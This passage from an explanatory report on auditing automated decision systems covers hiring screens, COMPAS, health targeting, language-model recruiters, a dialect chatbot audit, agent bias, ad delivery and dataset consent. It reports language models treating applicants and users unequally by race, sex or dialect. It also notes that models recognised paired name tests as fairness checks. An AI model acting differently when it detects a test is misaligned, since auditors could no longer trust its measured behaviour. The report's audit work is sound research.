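Pooling can also produce a gap that exists in neither job. Suppose 80% of each group's applicants are selected for job 1 and 20% for job 2. If group A sends 90 of its 100 applications to job 1 and 10 to job 2, and group B does the reverse, the pooled selection rates are 74% for group A and 26% for group B. Employers who follow the EEOC's instructions avoid both errors because they assess each job separately. The EEOC wrote those instructions for employers, however, and a vendor may hold records from hundreds of them.

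### The pymetrics study

For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained such records from pymetrics, the screening company that had earlier contracted academics to audit it. This time the company had no right to veto or edit the research, although it could ask for confidential information to be removed.

Applicants to a pymetrics client play online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation, as the company does in its own published results. Employers choose how to use the recommendations, but the average position attracted 2,404 applications, so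 recruiters were unlikely to consider many people the model had not recommended.

The records covered 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The pooled selection rates were 52.5% for Black applicants and 58.3% for white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. Researchers from pymetrics had previously reported pooled figures that also passed.

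Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. They excluded positions where too few applicants had given their race, so the number of positions tested differs between groups.

| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled selection rate | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
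| Positions tested | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 47 (5.32%) | 82 (10.62%) | 6 (0.80%) | 4 (0.46%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 14.74% | 25.87% | 1.56% | 0.82% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one of them | 18.53% | 30.70% | 2.03% | 1.09% |

The 82 positions with adverse impact against Black applicants were about a tenth of those tested, but they received more than a quarter of the applications from Black applicants. The models still recommended many Black applicants for these positions, so the shortfall in recommendations was less than a quarter of their applications. If the models had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most selected group, they would have recommended another 11,513 of their applications, or 7.45% of all the applications they submitted. For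 Asian applicants, the shortfall was 29,320 applications.

The results were worse for Black women in one respect, because positions with adverse impact against them made up 8.48% of those tested but received 43.84% of Black women's applications. The EEOC's guidelines do not require employers to make comparisons for subgroups defined by both race and sex, on the reasoning that a procedure with no adverse impact by race or by sex is unlikely to have one against a subgroup.

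At the usual threshold, about one comparison in twenty will look significant when there is no real difference, so testing 772 positions could produce nearly 40 false alarms, although some would still have an impact ratio above 0.8. Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the tests from strongest evidence to weakest and requires stronger evidence than usual before a test counts. This is meant to keep false alarms to an expected 5% of the positive results. The correction reduced the number of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants from 136 (17.6%) to 82. The corrected figure better describes the vendor as a whole, but a regulator investigating a single employer may reasonably look at the uncorrected result for that employer's position, as the researchers acknowledge.

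The larger weakness is missing data. Almost 60% of applicants had no race on record, partly because employers decide whether pymetrics may ask for it. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they underestimated the total adverse impact, because they could not count affected applicants of unknown race and had to leave out many positions. They are probably right about the number of people affected. The percentages, however, could be too high or too low if people who withhold their race perform differently in the games from people who disclose it. An auditor can calculate upper and lower bounds for these percentages.

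The earlier audit by contractors had inspected seven pymetrics models and found that the company constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. The two findings are compatible because seven models are a small sample, and a model can satisfy the four-fifths rule for the people on whom the company tests it but fail for the people who later apply. The later study covers only one vendor, whose games differ from tools that read résumés, and it could not establish whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well. It still makes a strong case for testing each position, and New York City's guidance on its audit law seems to permit the kind of pooling that concealed the problem here.

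### Applicants rejected everywhere

Because pymetrics served so many employers, Bommasani and colleagues could also check whether the same people kept failing. An applicant's game results stay on file and count for any other application within 330 days. Some employers used the same model, so an applicant rejected by one was certain to fail at the other.

Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. The average position rejected 41.8% of its applicants, so if each decision had been independent of the others, around 0.418⁴, or 3%, would have been rejected all four times. The study's more exact comparison, which uses the rejection rate of each position, shows more people rejected everywhere than independence would predict, at every number of applications. Its headline figure is that 4% of people with ten applications were rejected everywhere, but only 522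 people applied exactly ten times, so this is about 20 people. The result for four applications is based on 35,712 people.

For comparison, the study also analysed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The number of applicants whom every company ignored was close to what independent decisions would produce. The contrast suggests, but does not prove, that sharing a vendor makes rejections cluster. The experimenters designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing, while real applicants differ. A weak candidate would fail repeatedly even if every employer used a different method, and the pymetrics records have no independent measure of candidates' strength.

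A simulation gives some idea of how much applying elsewhere could help people who are rejected. pymetrics ran a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, which produced usable results for 939 people. Each would have been recommended by at least 52 models. But no one applies for every job, so the researchers also simulated a wider but more realistic choice of jobs. Applicants then needed 25 applications to bring the risk of getting no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

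An audit of one employer cannot detect whether the same person is being rejected by many employers, because that requires linking the person's applications to different companies. This harm can also occur without any disparity by race or sex. Someone whom every model rejects for slow reactions in a game may have no claim under discrimination law, although the plaintiff in *Mobley v. Workday*, a US lawsuit against a vendor of hiring software, also alleges repeated rejection across employers.

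### Error rates and the COMPAS dispute

Selection rates are useful for auditing decisions such as hiring, where a large difference between groups needs an explanation, but they are less useful in criminal justice. Few people would want a court to detain equal shares of every group regardless of what the defendants were likely to do, so auditors there have focused on mistakes.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method behind the newsroom's 2016 investigation. ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. Courts there used COMPAS mainly to help decide whether to release people before trial. ProPublica matched the scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, then checked whether each person had a new arrest within two years. COMPAS rates defendants from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted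 a defendant as flagged if the score was 5 or more, the range that the vendor, Northpointe, labels medium or high risk.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| False negative rate | 27.99% | 47.72% |
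| Precision | 63% | 59% |

The false positive rate is the share of people without a new arrest whom COMPAS had flagged. This was 805 out of 1,795 for Black defendants, nearly twice the rate for white defendants. The false negative rate, the share of people with a new arrest whom COMPAS had not flagged, was higher for white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants.

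Northpointe replied that the right measure was precision, the share of flagged people who are later arrested again. Precision was similar across the groups, though slightly higher for Black defendants. Other critics examined calibration, which requires people with the same score to have the same chance of a new arrest regardless of group, and found that COMPAS satisfied it.

Both sides' figures were correct. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that they were arguing about measures that cannot all be equal across groups when the groups' base rates differ. A base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome, in this case a new arrest. In the Broward data, it was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

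A simple example illustrates the conflict. A tool is used on two groups of 100 people, and in each group it detects 80% of the true cases with a precision of 0.8.

- **Group with 50 true cases.** The tool detects 40 of them. For a precision of 0.8, those 40 must be four-fifths of everyone it flags, so it flags 50 people, 10 of them wrongly. Another 50 people are not true cases, so the false positive rate is 10/50, or 0.20.
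- **Group with 20 true cases.** The tool detects 16 and flags 20 people, 4 of them wrongly. There are 80 people who are not true cases, so the false positive rate is 4/80, or 0.05.

An innocent person in the first group is four times as likely to get a flag, although the tool is equally precise and equally good at detecting cases in both groups. The general formula, with *p* for the base rate, is:

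false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × detection rate

If precision and detection are the same for two groups, only the first term can differ, and it rises with the base rate. The false positive rates therefore differ unless the base rates are equal or the tool never flags anyone wrongly. Equalizing the false positive rates requires unequal detection or unequal precision. The tool could have a false positive rate of 0.05 in both groups and keep its precision, but only by detecting 10 of the 50 true cases in the first group instead of 40. Or it could have a false positive rate of 0.20 and a detection rate of 0.8 in both groups. It would then flag 16 people correctly and 16 wrongly in the second group, so a flag would be right half the time there, compared with 80% of the time in the first group. A judge who gave every flag the same weight would treat the second group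 unfairly.

Moving the cut-off does not solve the problem. Chouldechova found that large differences in error rates remained at a higher cut-off than the one ProPublica used to flag people, which some critics had called too low. Chouldechova also cites work by Kleinberg and colleagues on a similar conflict for the scores themselves. In general, a calibrated score cannot have equal averages across the two groups both among people with the outcome and among people without it.

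### Choosing between the measures

The difference in false positives can still cause harm, even though meeting every standard at once is mathematically impossible. Chouldechova modelled a simple policy in which a flag leads to a longer sentence. If a flag added one year, then among people who would not have been arrested again, the average sentences of two groups would differ by one year multiplied by the difference in the groups' false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures, that comes to about 11 extra weeks for Black defendants.

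The choice of measure should therefore depend on what a flag leads to. If people can lose their freedom because of a flag, the false positive rate measures the burden on those who did nothing further to deserve it. Other risk scores help officials decide who should receive support, and there a false negative may be the more serious mistake because it leaves out someone who needed help. In both cases, precision matters to the person reading the score. An auditor who publishes only one of these figures has made a moral choice for the reader, and publishing all of them along with the base rates takes almost no extra work.

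A tool that is equally precise across races may not be equally precise across other groups. ProPublica found that, among people COMPAS rated high risk, 61.2% of men reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women, so a high score overstated women's risk relative to men's. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

The base rates are themselves questionable, because ProPublica and Northpointe both measured reoffending by arrests, and a group that the police watch more closely will have more arrests for the same behaviour. Some people whom COMPAS appeared to flag correctly may have differed from others mainly in getting caught. Chouldechova's formula cannot correct for this difference in policing, because it holds for whatever outcome the auditor uses.

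*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's dataset also included too high a proportion of reoffenders, which raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error affected precision but hardly changed the false positive rates, which are calculated only from people who did not reoffend. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds, but the exact base rates used in the later debate need more caution.

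### Predicting the wrong thing

All of these error rates compare the system's prediction with an outcome. If that outcome is a poor stand-in for what the organisation cares about, a system can pass an audit and still do harm. A well-known case is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes a 2019 finding that the algorithm predicted patients' future costs instead of their medical need. Health systems had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so at any given risk score the Black patients were considerably sicker.

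Suppose two patients have equally severe diabetes. One sees a specialist every month and costs $10,000 a year, while the other can seldom get an appointment and costs $4,000. A model that predicts both bills correctly will rank the first patient higher for extra help. An auditor who checks the predictions against the bills will find nothing wrong, but the second patient still misses out on help, partly because they received too little care before.

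The researchers could see the problem because they compared the scores with patients' health as well as their costs. Ragnedda and Ruiu report that if the algorithm had predicted something closer to need, the proportion of Black patients chosen for extra support would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%. Few improvements to the model's accuracy could have had as large an effect. Auditors should therefore ask what a system predicts, who chose that target and why, and then find at least one other measure of what that target is supposed to represent.

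The same question applies to the other two systems. COMPAS predicts arrests, which are a proxy for crimes. The pymetrics models identify applicants whose game results resemble those of current employees, a proxy for job performance. If an employer's past hiring was discriminatory, its current employees may be a poor standard for choosing new ones. Bommasani and colleagues had no data on job performance, so they could not check whether the proxy was valid.

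### People and harms outside the records

Records of decisions are the most direct evidence of how a system has treated people, and they can reveal gaps that nobody suspected. But they begin only when someone applies. If a job advertisement puts off most women and the few who do apply are unusually well qualified, the impact ratio may be perfect. Under the EEOC's guidelines, discouraging applicants from one group can count as adverse impact even when the selection rates are close, but an auditor who has only the vendor's file will not know who was discouraged from applying. The EEOC's calculation also leaves out people who withdraw, so a long or confusing online assessment could lead many older applicants to withdraw without affecting the figures.

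The applicant pool can also make an employer look worse than it should. An employer that makes a special effort to recruit from an underrepresented group may attract more people with little relevant experience and end up with a lower impact ratio than a competitor that made no such effort. The EEOC allows for this when it interprets a low ratio, but an automated audit report may not.

Records of decisions often lack the outcomes that auditors most need to measure error rates. Nobody knows how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. A defendant whom a judge keeps in jail because of a high score has less opportunity to be arrested for a new offense, and may look like a false positive for that reason alone. Auditors can restrict the analysis to people who were free for the whole period, but those people are not a random sample of everyone who was scored.

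An auditor also cannot tell from a gap between groups what caused it. Group membership may have influenced the system directly or through a feature such as a postcode, or the groups may have differed in something relevant to the job. Ferrara proposes testing whether a ranking still depends on group membership after accounting for the relevant features. The result depends on which features the auditor accepts as relevant. For instance, an employer may see years of unbroken employment as a neutral criterion, while mothers may see it as unfair. Biases can also cancel out. A system that favours women for one characteristic and marks them down for another might select men and women at equal rates while judging individual women by different standards from men.

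Some harms do not appear in records of decisions. Ragnedda and Ruiu point out that an organisation may save money by automating its decisions while shifting the burden of delay, paperwork and appeals to the people affected. A benefits office might wrongly stop a claimant's payments and restore them two months later, after the claimant has made repeated phone calls and borrowed money for rent. If the office's database keeps only the final decision, the auditor will count that case as correct.

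## Auditing harm with controlled test inputs

An outsider with no access to an organisation's records can test its system by sending it made-up cases. In a controlled-input test, the auditor submits inputs that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as an applicant's name, and compares the responses. The method applies to software the same paired testing used on landlords and employers. Because the auditor wrote both inputs, they know the only way the inputs differ, which an auditor working from records does not, and can attribute a consistent difference in the responses to it.

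### Running a test

To audit a tool that screens résumés, an auditor first needs résumés that give no hint of race or sex. These can be real ones with the personal details removed or invented ones, which language models can write cheaply. But Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, warn that a model asked to write a résumé for a candidate from a particular group may also change how qualified the candidate seems. The researchers, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, have the model write a neutral résumé first and add the hint of race or sex in a separate step.

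The signal of group membership might be a name, a pronoun or a way of writing. Each group needs many names, or the result could reflect the system's response to one particular name. The auditor gives every résumé a name from each group, or assigns names at random, and shuffles the order if the system sees several candidates together. This design is easy to get wrong. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), the results seemed to turn against Black applicants by 0.32 points when the instructions were reworded. But the Black and white names in that part of the study were on different applications, and when they were on the same applications the effect was only 0.01.

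The auditor then submits many pairs, plus some exact repeats to measure random variation in the answers. Finally, the auditor estimates the average difference and its margin of error.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, provide a good example. They took 6,006 real US job postings and made four pairs of applicants for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The applicants in a pair were identical except that one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black one. For each applicant, a language model answered yes or no to a phone interview. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave both applicants the same answer in 22,628 pairs. It accepted only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. With *b* and *c* for those two counts and *n* for the number of pairs:

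gap = (*b* − *c*)/*n* = (953 − 443)/24,024 ≈ 2.12 percentage points

margin of error = 1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n* ≈ 0.30 percentage points

The gap is therefore probably between about 1.8 and 2.4 points. Gao and colleagues got almost the same range with a method that accounts for the four pairs sharing a job posting. With only 500 pairs, the margin of error would have been about 2.1 points, as large as the gap.

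GPT-3.5 rejected applicants with Black-sounding names about a quarter more often than otherwise identical applicants with white-sounding names. But because it accepted 91% of applicants, the impact ratio was about 0.98, and the model would easily pass the four-fifths rule.

### Language models as recruiters

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024), an early audit of this kind, used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. The researchers made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four racial groups and two sexes, and asked eight models to rate the applicants from 1 to 5. As a check, they also asked the models to state each applicant's race and sex, and the answers mostly matched what the application was meant to signal. The models generally rated women moderately above men, and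 Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately above white ones. The district's racial diversity might have influenced the ratings, so the researchers repeated the test on GPT-3.5 with a mostly white district in West Virginia and found the same pattern.

*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies from 2025 that also found gaps. An and colleagues had a GPT model score about 361,000 résumés, and it gave women higher scores but Black men lower ones. Karvonen and Marks found that simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic context. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

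Gao and colleagues tested 14 models, and GPT-3.5 was the only one that favoured white names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Most of the later models also favoured women. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers overcorrected in some models when they tried to train bias out. This is plausible, but they did not test the cause, and GPT-3.5 was their only model from 2023.

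Keita and colleagues asked five models to estimate salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. The average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions, depending on the model and the role it was playing.

Vohra and Ravikiran tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage, and found no reliable gap. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. In hiring, the acceptance rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 points, with a margin of error of about 0.4. But they used only 12 basic profiles in each field, so the result may not hold for other kinds of applicant.

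### Why the results disagree

Even audits of the same model can reach opposite results. GPT-3.5 favoured minority applicants in Gaebler and colleagues' test but white names in Gao and colleagues' test. Gaebler's team used the version available in April 2024, gave it full applications with interview transcripts, and asked for a rating. Gao's team, which lists a May 2023 release, gave the model a short profile and asked for a yes or no. Readers cannot tell from the two papers which of these differences mattered.

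The results for another OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, are easier to reconcile. It accepted women more often than men in Gao and colleagues' test, but in Keita and colleagues' test it gave the male versions salaries about $900 higher when it played an ordinary recruiter. Besides different names, the male versions had descriptions such as "decisive" and the female versions had ones such as "empathetic". In a follow-up with 300 résumés, the researchers varied the descriptions separately from the name, title and pronouns. Only the descriptions made a clear difference to GPT-4o-mini's estimates. For the other three models in the follow-up, a male name, title and pronouns alone raised the ordinary recruiter's estimate by 1.2% to 1.5%.

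The wording of a job posting can also affect candidates' scores. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) varied this wording and found that assertive language lowered the scores of female candidates, while language about cooperation partly reversed the penalty. The study stated each candidate's group outright, and that label had the largest influence, so the results may not carry over to tests that use names.

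Whether the model scores candidates one at a time or ranks them together may also change the result. In an earlier study of charitable aid, models favoured minority claimants when rating them singly but penalised some when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for this reversal in hiring, lending and triage and did not find it. However, the first candidate on a list gained about 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to any difference between groups in their rankings. An auditor who always listed the white applicant first could easily mistake this advantage for racial bias.

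Nearly all of these audits tested general-purpose models with prompts the researchers wrote. An employer's tool may use a different model, instructions and cut-off, so none of the results establishes whether a particular employer's tool is biased.

### Dialect and quality of service

Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, tested whether Amazon's deployed shopping chatbot, Rufus, worked equally well for people who write in different dialects. They took example questions that Amazon had published and used a rule-based program to rewrite them in five dialects, including African American English and Singaporean English. Some versions also had typos or no punctuation. They entered all 720 prompts into the app by hand and marked each answer for errors and expressions of uncertainty.

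Rufus gave significantly more wrong answers to prompts in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than in standard American English. Many of the failures occurred because African American and Singaporean English often leave out the verb "is", as in "This jacket machine washable?" Rufus got 6 of 108 product questions (6%) wrong when they included the verb. It got 25 of 36 (69%) wrong when the verb was missing, because it searched for other products instead of answering. The exact figures are uncertain because the prompts were variations on a smaller set of questions, but the gap is very large and gives Amazon a specific problem to fix.

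Earlier researchers gave language models pairs of tweets, one in African American English and one in standard English, and found that the models associated the African American English tweets with less prestigious jobs and with crime. Harvey and colleagues object that the crowdworkers who wrote the standard versions often removed swear words and made the text more formal. The models may have been responding to those changes as well as to the dialect.

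The rewriting program failed to change many Chicano English prompts, and it altered some Appalachian English ones so heavily that the researchers had to generate them again. Harvey and colleagues accept that their results show bias against text in a dialect, and that prompts written by real speakers would be better evidence about people.

### Everyday choices by AI agents

AI agents, which carry out tasks on a person's behalf, make many small choices that no hiring or lending audit would cover. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for bias in such choices in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*. A language model wrote the test cases, and members of the public then judged which ones most needed attention.

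The researchers took activities from the American Time Use Survey, which classifies how Americans spend their days. For each activity, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote a scenario with two reasonable options, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. The model then chose an option while playing 20 different characters from each group, with groups defined by race, gender identity or political ideology. The researchers calculated the share of each group that chose a given option, then subtracted the lowest share from the highest. If 18 of 20 characters in the highest group called the nurse and 8 of 20 in the lowest did, the difference would be 0.5.

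They kept 506 cases with statistically significant differences, covering all 17 of the survey's main categories. In nearly half of these cases, every character in at least one group made the same choice. Some patterns recurred across unrelated scenarios. Non-binary characters tended to choose privacy, for instance by waiting for an enclosed service window instead of using an open desk. Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose formal channels, such as an online booking system, 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for white, Black and Asian characters. An agent that assumed real users from those two groups preferred informal channels could leave them with fewer written records if they later needed a refund or wanted to complain.

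The atlas cannot show how common such bias is, because the researchers deliberately searched for it. They tried 804 combinations of activity and trait, rewrote failed scenarios up to three times and did not correct for the repeated attempts. Even if there were no real differences between the groups, up to about 150 combinations could have passed by chance. When the researchers reran 306 cases on models from Google and Alibaba, the groups came out in a similar order more than 90% of the time, so random variation in the answers probably doesn't explain most of these cases. But the reruns used the same characters, each with an invented background and personality, so some differences may come from those biographies rather than the group label.

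In the public part of the audit, 500 US adults made 8,010 choices between pairs of cases. Individuals agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance. As a group, they prioritized high-stakes decisions and cases in which a whole group behaved identically, while the size of the difference mattered only for political ideology. They also failed to flag some stereotypes. When female characters were more likely to set off an outdoor siren because of a stranger at the door, one participant objected that this made women look fearful, but another thought it was realistic. Public rankings can draw attention to cases that experts overlook, but a low ranking is poor evidence that a case is harmless.

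### Who sees an advertisement

Advertising tests reverse the usual design by keeping the target audience the same, changing the advertisement and measuring who receives it. An advertisement may reach mostly men because the advertiser targeted them, because more men were online or because other advertisers paid more to reach women. To isolate the effect of the platform's delivery algorithm, the auditor runs two advertisements at the same time with the same target audience, budget and objective. The outside factors affect both equally, so a difference in who receives them points to the algorithm.

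Budgets have to match because budget alone affects who sees an advertisement. *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), a study of Facebook, found that the same advertisement reached an audience that was over 55% men on a very low budget and under 45% men on a high one. Even with equal budgets and targeting, some of the study's housing advertisements reached audiences that were over 72% Black, compared with just over half for others.

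In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) tested whether platforms skewed the delivery of job ads by gender in a way that they could not justify by differences in qualifications. They paired ads for jobs with similar requirements but different workforces, such as driving for Domino's, where pizza delivery drivers are mostly men, and for Instacart, a grocery service with more women drivers. They found a gender skew on Facebook that qualifications could not explain, but found no such skew on LinkedIn.

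An auditor can run these tests with only an ordinary advertiser's account, but has to know who saw the advertisements. At the time of the study, Facebook reported recipients' age and gender, while LinkedIn reported neither. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024) explores whether auditors can use estimates of recipients' demographic groups instead.

### Objections to made-up inputs

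A name can suggest education, income or citizenship as well as race, so a system that marks down a Black-sounding name might be responding to the poverty it associates with the name. Using many names and other signals of race reduces this problem but probably cannot remove it. The problem weakens claims about the cause of the harm more than claims about the harm itself, which is the same for the applicant either way. Auditors should also check that the system detects the signal. The models in Keita and colleagues' study almost always identified the Black, Hispanic, Arab and Asian versions of a résumé, but identified the Native American versions only 48% of the time.

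Made-up inputs may also fail to resemble real use, and a model may recognise them as a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave models four identical applications with different names, the models ranked them all equal. They did the same when the applications differed only in a detail such as a hobby. When asked what the exercise was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. Such a tie is weak evidence of how a model would treat real applicants. The researchers therefore also gave the candidates different qualifications, balanced across the groups, and the models then described the exercise as a fairness test only 2% of the time. To find out how small a bias this design could detect, they added biases of known size to the triage rankings. The test recovered a bias of 0.5 places almost exactly but could not reliably detect one of 0.1.

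Vendors also change or retire models between tests. OpenAI retired GPT-3.5 before Keita and colleagues could include it in their follow-up. But the tests are cheap enough to repeat whenever a vendor updates its model.

A small average difference can hide large differences for individuals. In Gao and colleagues' data, the racial gap for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was 0.16 points, indistinguishable from zero. Yet in 2,803 of the 24,024 pairs, or about one in nine, the model accepted one applicant and rejected the other. These rejections fell almost equally on both groups, so they cancelled out in the average.

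*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) tested how candidates' names affect AI summaries of their résumés. Models summarized the same résumé under eight different names, and another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the candidate's fit for the job from 1 to 10. When GPT-4o-mini saw only the sentence that evaluated the candidate, the groups' average scores were nearly equal. But in 14.0% of cases the scores for the eight names differed by at least 2 points, compared with 5.4% when it read the résumé itself. The name was often not the main cause. Between 72% and 88% of the summaries whose wording changed sharply with the name also changed sharply when the researchers ran the same name twice. Auditors can report how many decisions changed as well as the average, and compare that number with the changes in exact repeats. Random variation can still arbitrarily deny someone an interview,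 even when the decision isn't racist.

### Combining tests with records

Gaebler and colleagues used both methods on the same applications. Women received the top rating more often than men, and Black and Hispanic applicants received it more often than white applicants. The estimates of these gaps were imprecise, and the gaps could have reflected either bias or better qualifications. Changing only the names and pronouns showed that the model responded to race and sex.

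A controlled test can also find bias that does not appear in records. If the women who apply are better qualified than the men, equal selection rates may hide a penalty against women. The auditor does not need the vendor's cooperation or the group labels of real applicants, and can run the test before anyone relies on the system.

A system can pass a name test and still disadvantage a group. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signals from applications, and the impact ratios hardly changed. They could still predict applicants' race and sex fairly well from what remained. A screener that isn't given names will treat two names identically, but it may still mark applicants down for career breaks. Auditors can find the resulting gap between men and women in records, even if nobody thought to test for it. They can also find out how many people the system rejected and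 whether recruiters followed its advice. Some tools, such as pymetrics, score how people play games, so changing the name on an application would test almost nothing.

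## Auditing consent to the use of personal data

A consent audit examines how a developer obtained its data. A face recognition product can be equally accurate for every group and still depend on photographs that its developer collected without asking the people in them. Auditors would not discover this by counting faces, comparing error rates or changing the names on résumés.

A wedding photograph that a photographer posted online in 2015 may later turn up in a set of training images. To audit consent, the auditor finds out which website the photograph came from, who uploaded it and what the couple knew about its publication. The auditor then checks whether the photographer's licence and the website's terms allow copying, and compares the original purpose, advertising a photography business, with the present one, training an image generator. Finally, the auditor checks what happens if the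 bride asks for the picture to be removed.

A lack of consent is also a question of bias when it affects some groups more than others. For example, women may be more likely than men to appear in pictures taken secretly, or privacy software may hide some people's faces less reliably than others'.

### Whose permission counts

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson et al., 2025) distinguishes the person an item of data is about from its owner, its uploader and the host of the website. With a wedding photo, for example, the photographer owns the copyright and the host sets the rules for automated copying, but only the couple can consent to the use of their faces. Licences and website rules are much easier to collect than this consent because a program can read them, so a large audit can end up checking the permission of the owner or host instead of the person the data is about.

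Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large image datasets*, describe a "Creative Commons fallacy". A Creative Commons licence lets other people reuse a work, but it covers only copyright, not the privacy of anyone in the picture. In Open Images, a large public dataset, Prabhu and Birhane found photographs of children that nobody had agreed to include, and confirmed this with the person who had uploaded them to the photo-sharing site Flickr.

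IBM relied on such licences for Diversity in Faces, a set of about a million Flickr photographs that it offered to researchers in 2019. IBM wanted to make face recognition fairer by giving developers more varied faces. NBC News then found photographers whose subjects did not know that IBM was using pictures of them. People could ask IBM to remove a photograph, but they had to identify it themselves, without a public list of the images. Prabhu and Birhane report that the dataset disappeared after such investigations.

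Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M dataset, released in 2016, contained about 10 million web photographs of some 100,000 people. The artist and researcher Adam Harvey found that it included journalists, activists and academics as well as celebrities. His project, MegaPixels, traced where face datasets came from and searched research papers to find out who was using them. Microsoft took MS-Celeb-1M offline in 2019, but many others already had copies.

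### Tiny Images and ImageNet

Researchers at MIT and New York University built 80 Million Tiny Images by searching the web for tens of thousands of nouns from WordNet, a database of English words. They saved the results as pictures only 32 pixels wide, under about 75,000 category names. They estimated that 23% of the pictures contained people, which comes to about 18 million.

Prabhu and Birhane checked the category names and counted the pictures under the offensive ones. Nearly 2,000 were labelled with a racial slur, according to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*, and the collection also included photographs taken up women's skirts. Its creators withdrew it in mid-2020, after press coverage of a draft of the audit. In a statement published by The Next Web (2020), they said the pictures were so small and numerous that even manual inspection could not guarantee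 the removal of every offensive one. They gave the labels and the offensive images as their reasons, not the lack of consent, so the same photographs with cleaner labels might well have stayed online.

Prabhu and Birhane also audited ImageNet, the collection behind many early successes in deep learning. Face detection software found people in 83,436 of the more than one million images in ImageNet's standard subset. The auditors used other software to score the images for sexual content, and used the scores to choose five categories to search by hand, including bikinis and miniskirts. They found 62 images that were pornographic or voyeuristic, or that otherwise exposed people's bodies.

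The software counted about 26,000 women and 71,000 men in the training images. These figures are rough, and the auditors consider guessing gender from appearance scientifically flawed. A representation audit would still report a shortage of women. But most of the people in the non-consensual pictures were women, and the auditors could easily identify them, including teachers and doctors, with commercial face search engines. Adding more scraped pictures of women would have reduced the shortage but could have exposed more women to this risk.

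The auditors withheld further details of these matches because publishing them could have drawn attention to the victims. Other researchers therefore cannot fully check that part of the audit. Consent auditors often have to choose between publishing evidence and protecting people, a choice that seldom arises in audits of selection rates.

### Personal data in CommonPool

DataComp CommonPool, which researchers released in 2023, is a table of 12.8 billion web links to images, each with a caption. Users get the images by running a program that downloads them from the original websites. They have downloaded CommonPool and its smaller versions more than 2.2 million times. CommonPool overlaps substantially with LAION-5B, a dataset that companies used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

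In April 2025, Hong and colleagues downloaded a random sample of 12.8 million entries, or 0.1% of the total. They used software to read text in the images and flag possible personal details, then checked the flagged items by hand because the software raised many false alarms. They found credit cards with security codes, passports, driving licences and US social security numbers. One picture showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, and its caption gave the child's full name and medical condition.

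For résumés, the team searched for words such as "curriculum vitae" and downloaded 3,634 matching images. Of these, 805 were legible résumés or cover letters that did not look fake. To confirm that these documents described real people, the team looked for an online profile or news article that shared at least three details with the document, such as job title, city and graduation year. They found one for 168 documents.

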